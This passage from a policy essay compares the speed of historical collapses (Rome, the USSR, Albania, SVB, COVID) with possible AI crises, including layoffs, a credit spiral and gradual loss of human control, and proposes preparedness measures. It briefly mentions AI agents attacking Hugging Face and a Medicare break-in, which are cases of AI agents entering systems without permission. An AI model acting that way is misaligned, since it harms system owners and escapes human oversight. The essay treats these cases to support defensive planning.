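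### Ten per cent of jobs in two years or twenty

The speed of the layoffs matters as much as their number. Suppose AI eliminates a tenth of the 160 million jobs in the United States. American employers already lay off roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Suppose also that the country can retrain a million displaced workers a year, and that none of them finds a job without retraining:

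| | Over two years | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each month | 667,000 | 67,000 |
| Increase in monthly layoffs | 39% | 4% |
| People waiting to retrain after two years | 14 million | None |
| Longest wait to complete retraining | 14 years | About a year |

The real queue would be shorter, since many people would find work without retraining. But ordinary turnover might help less than the table suggests, because hundreds of thousands of accountants and programmers would be applying for the same kinds of jobs just as employers stopped offering them.

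In the slower case, employers might not need to dismiss anyone. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year, while the country loses only 0.5 per cent of its jobs. But if all the losses fell on occupations that make up a fifth of employment, those occupations would shrink by half over the twenty years, or by 2.5 per cent of their original size each year. Retirements could still cover the cuts at first, but only if employers hired almost nobody, which would leave young people unable to start those careers.

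### The Depression and the China shock

The Great Depression was a larger shock than the one Citrini imagines. US unemployment rose from about 3 per cent in 1929 to about 25 per cent in 1933. The federal government began making relief grants in May 1933, more than three and a half years after the stock market crash. Congress created a national unemployment insurance system in 1935, but most states didn't pay benefits until 1938 or later.

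Democracy survived in the United States, where voters replaced President Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt in 1932. In Germany, registered unemployment rose from about 1.3 million in September 1929 to more than 6 million in early 1932. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, and Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

Unemployment alone can't explain the difference, because it was extremely high in both countries. The German republic was little more than a decade old when the crisis began, and many of its judges, officers and politicians had never accepted it. From 1930 its chancellors relied on presidential decrees instead of parliamentary majorities. They cut wages and benefits during the slump, while Roosevelt expanded relief.

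Unemployed Germans were not the Nazis' main source of new support either. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) found that they were more likely to turn to the Communists. The Nazis gained more among people such as shopkeepers and self-employed craftsmen, who were suffering economically but were less likely to become unemployed. In an AI crisis, too, the strongest political reaction might come from people who still have jobs but fear losing them.

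The China shock, the rapid growth of Chinese exports from the 1990s, was much slower. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the shock caused the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. Even the higher figure averages only about 17,000 jobs a month, or 1 per cent of ordinary layoffs. By the standard of the worked example, the country should have absorbed the losses easily.

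But the losses were concentrated in towns that made furniture, clothes and other goods that China could make more cheaply. Few workers moved away, and falling local incomes hurt shops and restaurants too. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the import shock levelled off around 2010 but that employment in the affected places was still depressed in 2019. Economists disagree about the national total, partly because other regions gained service jobs, though these did little for people who had lost jobs in the affected towns and stayed there.

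Office work is more common in large cities, where a displaced worker has more employers to choose from. That advantage shrinks if those employers all cut the same jobs at once.

### How fast money reached people in 2020

Shearing thinks governments could prevent Citrini's spiral by taxing excess profits and spending the money, and points to the pandemic as evidence that they can act on a large scale. In the United States, President Trump signed a $2.2 trillion relief law on 27 March 2020, only 14 days after declaring a national emergency. The law added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people. Congress chose the same amount for everyone largely because many state computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former wage.

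New claims for unemployment benefits had meanwhile risen from fewer than 300,000 a week to more than 6 million. The Labor Department's inspector general later found that, after the law was signed, states took an average of 25 days to begin paying the $600 supplement, 38 days to begin paying the self-employed, and 50 days to begin paying people who had used up their normal benefits. Many individuals waited longer. The share of first payments that arrived within three weeks fell from about nine in ten before the pandemic to about half by June 2020.

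The federal tax authority was faster because it already had bank details for millions of households. Its first payments, of up to $1,200 a person, arrived in mid-April, less than three weeks after the law was signed. A government could therefore prepare for an AI crisis by keeping households' bank details up to date and repairing the states' computer systems.

Governments would probably take longer to detect the crisis than they did in 2020, when they closed businesses themselves and knew the date. Citrini expects well-paid workers to live on their savings for two or three quarters, so the fall in their incomes would not show up in spending data during that time. Chen points out that companies may begin by leaving posts unfilled, so there may be no layoffs to count.

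Existing unemployment benefits would also do little for Citrini's product manager, who earned about $3,460 a week. If she lived in California, she would receive at most $450 a week at 2025 rates, or 13 per cent of her salary. The payments would last up to 26 weeks, about as long as she looks for work before she starts driving. To protect the mortgage market, the government would need a new programme for people who had recently been well off, which could be hard to defend to voters who earned less.

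In the scenario, politicians are still debating such a programme in June 2028, at least eight months after new benefit claims reach 487,000 a week. That delay is plausible because parties would have more to disagree about than they did in 2020, when hardly anyone blamed workers or companies for the virus and most politicians expected the emergency to be temporary. An AI crisis would make some people very rich and leave others wondering whether their jobs would ever return.

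### What the employment data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do, divides them into five groups, and compares employment in the two most exposed groups with employment in the other three.

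After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Relative to its November 2022 level, employment was therefore 19 per cent lower in the more exposed occupations, which is the gap the study reports. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Most of it came from reduced hiring, and there was no similar gap among experienced workers.

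Total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent over the same period, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample includes only firms that survived throughout and overrepresents large ones, so national growth was probably slower. US unemployment was 4.28 per cent in early 2026, according to Citadel.

Critics, including economists at Google, challenged the first version of the study as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Rising interest rates could have reduced hiring in the same occupations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the US and Britain beginning in 2022. That timing casts doubt on AI as the only cause, since ChatGPT didn't exist for most of that year.

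Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked and is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks instead of to help with them. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, though AI probably caused part of it.

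Studies of the whole labour market have mostly found that AI has had little effect. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at Yale used a national household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations among American workers was changing. It was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, and some of the change began before ChatGPT was released. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. They found no meaningful effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than about 2 per cent. Their data end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could complete long tasks.

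Business use of AI is growing steadily. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Minneapolis Fed and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by the spring of 2031. The survey counts a shop that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as a company that has automated a department, so it could miss rapid change at a few large employers. For example, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary.

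The evidence fits the early stage of Citrini's scenario, but it also fits a slow adjustment in which older workers keep their jobs and fewer young people are hired. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now updates the payroll figures regularly, which could help distinguish between the two. New claims for unemployment benefit are one of the government's fastest economic statistics, but they are a poor substitute at this stage because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim.

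## What the cases share and where they differ

The fast phase of a crisis has lasted anywhere from 13 minutes to more than a century, and its length is a poor predictor of whether anyone could stop the crisis. The last three rows of the table are projections from models and scenarios.

| Case | Build-up | Fast phase | First reliable warning | Response time | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, about 1200 BCE | Unknown | Up to 20–30 years for the Hittite state; a few decades to 150 years for the region | Perhaps the second failed harvest, about 1197 BCE | Years for Egypt's farming measures; otherwise unknown | Egypt's monarchy, Phoenician ports |
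| Western Roman Empire | Disputed | 70 years | Loss of Carthage, 439 | Unfinished after 29 years | The eastern empire; courts and tax offices in Italy |
| Southern Maya kingdoms | Unclear | 24 to 127 years, depending on the region | None that rulers could tell from an ordinary drought | Unknown | Some northern cities, for a time |
| Soviet Union | About 16 years of slow growth | 128 days | Miners' strikes, July 1989 (in hindsight) | Unfinished after two years | The republics' governments |
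| Albania, 1997 | Over a year | About 16 weeks | September 1995 | 19 months, until foreign troops arrived | Little, though output recovered in 1998 |
| US share prices, 6 May 2010 | Hours | 13 minutes | The price fall itself | Immediate, by computer | The companies behind the shares |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | About a year | One day | Bond losses, by the end of 2022 | Three days from the start of the run | Payments and most other banks |
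| COVID-19 in Britain | Weeks | Weeks, with patients doubling every 3–5 days | January 2020 | 83 days from first alert to lockdown | Food, payments, public order |
| AI agents attack Hugging Face, 2026 | Unknown | Three days | Hugging Face's own detection | Two days to stop it, nine to trace it | Services outside the affected systems |
| *Projection:* intelligence explosion | Years, perhaps already begun | Months to a few years | Probably a company's private records | 40 months for the EU's AI Act | Unknown |
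| *Projection:* gradual disempowerment | Decades | None, or a sudden end | Ambiguous | Grows as skills fade | Formal institutions, at least outwardly |
| *Projection:* jobs and credit crisis | About a year | 12 to 18 months | Benefit claims, late 2027 | More than eight months | Most mortgages |

Albania's crisis unfolded far more slowly than the run on Silicon Valley Bank but did far more damage, partly because officials ignored early warnings. Institutions limited the damage fastest in 2010 and 2023, when an exchange and a government, respectively, had decided in advance who or what could order a response.

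The table can't show how often societies collapse or how long a typical collapse takes, because historians remember these cases for their dramatic events. Larger datasets reduce this selection bias, but they mostly measure something else.

### How long states last

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age, so an old empire was no more likely to end in a given year than a young one.

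Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, reached the same conclusion with 168 empires, four times as many. The empires lasted 298 years on average. If the risk of ending is constant, the chance of lasting at least *t* years is e^(−*t*/298), so an empire of any age has about a 3.3 per cent chance of ending in the next ten years. The formula also implies that half of all empires end within 207 years, which is close to the 210 years in the data.

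Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) disagree in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, they studied 324 premodern states and found similar patterns in Europe, China and the Americas. The result also held in a second dataset, of 291 polities, and when the team left out dynasties, which often end because of family quarrels.

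The two datasets are not independent, because Luke Kemp, a co-author, compiled the list of 324 states partly from the second dataset, Seshat (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). Ciliberti took the average lifespan from the same data he was testing, which makes a good fit easier to get. The empires he studied were already about two-thirds of their maximum size on their official start dates, so the records may leave out the early years in which Scheffer and colleagues see an advantage for young states.

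The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because both give a roughly constant risk after the first 200 years. The headline of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is therefore misleading. Reaching 200 years does not mean a state is about to collapse, and on Ciliberti's figures about half of all empires last longer than that.

These studies measure how long states lasted, not how quickly they fell. A state that ends in a week-long coup after 200 years and one that spends the last 80 of its 200 years falling apart are both recorded as lasting 200 years. Kemp warns that an end date may mark a full collapse, a new ruling family or a constitutional change, such as Rome's shift from republic to empire. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where he developed the dataset, hopes to separate these in later versions. Until someone does, lifespan statistics can't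 show whether collapses usually take days or decades.

### Is ruin faster than growth?

Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence, thinks decline is usually faster than growth. In his 2011 blog post *The Seneca Effect*, he named this pattern after the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote that "increases are of sluggish growth, but the way to ruin is rapid."

*Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) shows how a society could decline faster than it grew. In the paper's simplest model, an economy uses up a non-renewable resource, and production rises and falls at the same rate. The paper then adds a bureaucracy that draws on the economy, and pollution that draws on everything. With these additions, the fall is usually steeper than the rise, because the resource supplies less while the bureaucracy keeps taking its share.

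But this depends on the parameters the modeller chooses. *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model* (2019) gets either a nearly symmetrical decline or a sudden drop from the same equations by changing a few parameters. *Growth and inequalities in a physicist's view* (2020) notes that there are also real cases of fast growth and slow decline.

The historical cases in the table seem to support Bardi. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years and lost its remaining authority in four months. Rome took centuries to build an empire in the West and lost it in seventy years. The cases are a weak test, though, because the usual definitions of collapse already require a fast loss.

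A better test comes from *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026), which fitted a curve to the territory of fourteen empires. The paper's start, peak and end dates give the length of each rise and decline. The decline was shorter than the rise in eleven cases. Britain's empire, for example, grew for 323 years and shrank for 57. The exceptions are the Islamic Caliphate (125 years of growth, 198 of decline), the Mongols (92 and 108) and the Mughals (136 and 143). Four of the eleven were wartime empires, such as Nazi Germany, that enemies defeated within a few years of their peak. Without those four, the decline was shorter in seven of ten cases.

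The curve itself adds less support than its good fit suggests. It gives an empire's size, as a share of its peak, as

exp[*s*(1 + *u* − e^*u*)], with *u* = α(*t* − *t*_max).

Here *t*_max is the year of the peak, α is how fast the costs of running the empire build up, and *s* is the early growth rate divided by α. For any positive α, the curve is lower a given number of years after the peak than the same number of years before it. With the values fitted to Britain, the curve is at 70 per cent of the empire's maximum territory 40 years before the peak and 9 per cent 40 years after it. For the Caliphate, the figures are 86 and 85 per cent. The model cannot produce a decline slower than the rise, so the closest it could come to the Caliphate's history was a nearly symmetrical curve.

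The choice of empires also matters. Roman and colleagues leave out the Roman, Byzantine and Ottoman empires because they don't meet the model's assumptions, but these had some of history's longest plateaus and slowest declines. The underlying records also tend to list an empire's greatest extent just before a major loss, which makes gradual retreats look sudden. To correct for this, the researchers smoothed a 90 per cent fall in Portuguese territory between 1820 and 1822. But Brazil, which made up most of that territory, declared independence in 1822, so they may have smoothed out a loss that really was sudden.

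Ciliberti's larger sample suggests a more mixed pattern. On average, empires that lasted less than three centuries stayed near their maximum size until the end, while longer-lived ones shrank over the last fifth of their lives. For a 500-year empire, that would be a century of visible decline.

The Seneca effect is therefore common but not universal. A country can also lose territory without its society collapsing. Britain's empire shrank quickly, but Britain's own economy grew.

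### Warning signs and false alarms

Societies may recover from shocks more slowly as they approach a collapse, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down. Suppose drought kills 100 people in a village. If the village regains half of the remaining loss every decade, it is 25 people short after twenty years. If it regains only a tenth, it is still 81 short, and the next drought hits before it has recovered. In a long population record, slower recovery appears as larger swings and as values closer to the ones just before them.

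Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) used radiocarbon dates as a rough measure of population among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe, and found these signs before population collapses in seven of nine regions. Scheffer and others (2021) found similar signs in the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, where tree rings in old timbers show when buildings were constructed. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Kemp and colleagues, BBC, 2025) lists Pueblo crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, when population and maize farming fell and violence rose.

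Both studies examined collapses that had already happened. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) showed that this can mislead, because a stable system sometimes collapses by chance, and researchers who select only those cases may see warning signs in random fluctuations. To learn how often the signs are wrong, researchers would also have to test societies that recovered.

Even a fairly good test would raise many false alarms. If states last 298 years on average and their risk of ending stays constant, each has about an 8 per cent chance of ending within 25 years. Among 1,000 states, 80 would end in that time and 920 would survive. If a test gave a warning for seven in nine of the states that ended and 20 per cent of those that survived, it would give 62 correct warnings and 184 false ones, so only about one warning in four would be right.

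A state that looks strong can also be unstable. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, model factions that choose between accepting the ruler and rebelling. In their model, a little discontent is normally harmless, but it can bring down a state that has become very unequal, and the state is least stable when its leaders have the most power. Lawson and Oak had no precise historical data to test this, though the Shah's Iran would fit the pattern.

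### Do people turn on one another?

Field studies of disasters since the 1950s have mostly found that panic is rare and that survivors and neighbours do much of the early rescue work. After bombs exploded on the London Underground in 2005, passengers in dark tunnels helped strangers, according to accounts studied by Drury, Cocking and Reicher. Officials who expect panic may hide a warning or send police to guard shops when people need rescuing. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans moved police from search and rescue to stopping looters. Many reports of murder and rape there later proved false.

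In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer describes how Kemp extends this criticism to the history of collapse. Kemp disputes the idea, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, that violence spreads as soon as authority disappears. He cites a survey of almost 3,000 Stone Age skeletons from more than 400 sites, in which only one site showed mass conflict. He also argues that ordinary people often gained when a state fell, because they no longer paid its taxes or did its forced labour. In the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, he says, maternal mortality dropped by 30 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent.

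This evidence has limits. The lives of people who had never lived under a state are a poor guide to how people fare when they suddenly lose one, along with the food deliveries and police they relied on. Somalia's improvement came after a 1992 famine that killed hundreds of thousands. Violence also rose in each of the Pueblo crises that Kemp and his colleagues describe.

Disasters usually leave the police and courts in place, or people expect them back soon. When Montreal's police went on strike for a day in October 1969, crowds looted shops and robbers held up several banks. Even without a police strike, the amount of disorder varies. Looters hit more than 1,600 shops when New York lost power for about a day in 1977, but a blackout of similar length in 2003 was mostly calm, probably because the city was in a much better state.

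The cases in the table suggest that public order depends on whether the state keeps working. Order broke down in Albania, where most of the army and police had deserted, but held in Britain in 2020, where the state still functioned. If an AI crisis cut power or wages, people would probably help each other a great deal at first. How long that lasted would depend on whether they could still get food and expected the authorities to return. Planners would be wrong to expect a mob on the first day or to assume that goodwill will last for months without supplies.

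### What repeated shocks do to recovery

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compares population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using radiocarbon dates to estimate how far each population fell and how well it recovered. Populations that had been through more downturns resisted later ones better and recovered faster. Farmers and herders suffered downturns more often than other groups but were more resilient overall.

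Frequent shocks may have taught people to store food or keep up ties with distant neighbours. Or the communities that failed to learn may have disappeared, leaving a record mostly of those that coped. Either way, the study is about recovery over decades and centuries, which is too late for many people.

Its main finding has a modern parallel in the response to COVID-19. SARS and MERS had prepared the governments of Taiwan and South Korea, while a mild swine flu pandemic had left Britain complacent. The AI incidents of 2026 could similarly teach companies and governments to respond faster, or persuade them that such incidents are always harmless.

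Among the cases in the table, recovery took from 23 minutes (share prices in 2010) to about four centuries (Bronze Age trade).

### What carries over to AI

Some lessons depend on people and institutions more than on the cause of a crisis, so they probably apply to AI too. Officials who already have legal powers act sooner. Warnings fail when their recipients have a reason to ignore them. Several institutions can weaken for years before a small event brings one down.

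The speeds of past collapses are a less reliable guide to an AI transition. No drought, army or virus in these cases became more harmful by improving the process that produced it, as AI might. Bank runs and epidemics also accelerate, but they run out of depositors or people to infect, whereas nobody knows how far an intelligence explosion would go before it reached its limits. A constant 3.3 per cent risk per decade, based on empires that fell to invasion or civil war, can't be converted into a probability of collapse caused by AI.

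The second difference is more hopeful. AI could help governments detect a crisis and plan a response, whereas drought didn't help the Hittites find grain. But this would shorten only some of the steps. In the Medicare break-in, 54 of the 88 days passed before OpenAI found the problem. Even if AI monitoring had found it within an hour, the site would have stayed online for 34 days unless OpenAI and the Australian agency had also acted faster. An AI monitor may also share weaknesses with the systems it watches, especially if the same company built both.

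Past collapses usually left outsiders who could help. *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, a forum post, notes that when the Soviet bloc broke up, the wider world economy absorbed the shock, but a global collapse would leave no outsiders to take over. If a few companies supply the same AI systems to hospitals, banks and armies in many countries, a fault could affect all of them at once.

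The post also argues that the historical record understates how often states collapse, because conquerors took over many weak states before they could fall apart. A commenter replies that invasions also caused many collapses, so collapse could be less likely today because invasions are relatively rare. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, which is another reason to distrust collapse rates taken from ancient states.

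### Matching measures to speed

| Speed of the crisis | What to arrange beforehand | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days | Automatic triggers, and named officials with the power and money to act | The trading halt of 2010; the bank guarantee of 2023 | Acting on a false alarm |
| Weeks to months | Testing capacity, shared data, emergency approval | South Korea's COVID-19 tests | Capacity that sits idle |
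| Years | Regular measurement, working payment systems, laws with review dates | The US tax authority's payments in 2020 | Rules and records that need constant updating |
| Decades | Protected monitoring budgets, reversible steps, practice without AI | A tax office that switches off its AI for a week a year | Slower service in most years |

Fast crises leave no time to argue about who is in charge, so governments have to settle that beforehand. They can also agree in advance on which events will trigger a response. For AI, a trigger could be an agent entering an outside computer system without permission, and the response could be to stop that agent at once and inform a regulator within hours. A trigger has to be something that people or machines can observe. "Loss of control" is too vague, because officials would spend the available time deciding whether it had happened.

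False alarms limit how drastic an automatic response should be. If only one alarm in four is right, as in the example of the 1,000 states, a measure is worth using only if the harm it prevents when the alarm is right is more than four times the harm it does each time it is used. A five-second trading halt easily meets that standard. Shutting down every AI system used by hospitals might not, so a sensible plan would start with small, reversible actions and require human approval for larger ones.

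An emergency brake does little against a slow loss of influence, because no single day looks like an emergency. Institutions need to measure the change and keep their decisions reversible. An agency that hands a task to AI could keep some trained staff and its own data, and avoid contracts that prevent it from switching suppliers. This costs money every year, and managers will be tempted to cut the spending after a few years without problems. The agency could make that harder by setting a limit in advance, such as expanding its use of AI only while staff can still take the work back within a month.

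Officials may not know at first whether they face a slow crisis or a sudden one. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a decade of slow damage ends in a blackout. Governments therefore need measures for both kinds of crisis, and some measures work for both. For example, staff who can run a payment system by hand preserve human control as decades pass, and they can keep wages paid during a sudden failure.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to organise such measures. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. This makes it a complement to proposals to slow development. They distinguish three kinds of intervention, which a hypothetical attack on a hospital illustrates:

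- **Avoidance** makes harmful use less likely, for example by prosecuting people who hire out AI systems for hacking.
- **Defence** stops the use from causing harm, for example by fixing the flaw the attacker would need.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, for example with backups and a plan for treating patients without computers.

Society would then work through a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and putting them into effect, and repeat it as AI changes.

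The framework is useful because it doesn't depend on predicting exactly which AI system will cause trouble. A hospital's backups help against human hackers, AI agents and burst pipes. But learning from harm and adapting takes time, and if a new capability arrives every few months while hospitals need a year to change their systems, they fall further behind each time. The first harm also has to be survivable. An engineered pandemic might leave too little time to learn, so the remedies would have to exist before the attack.

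A slow loss of human influence creates a different problem for the framework, because the courts, ministries and newspapers that would run the cycle might themselves be losing their independence. Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples, but a ministry that relied on AI to assess that risk might get a reassuring answer and have nobody left who could check it.
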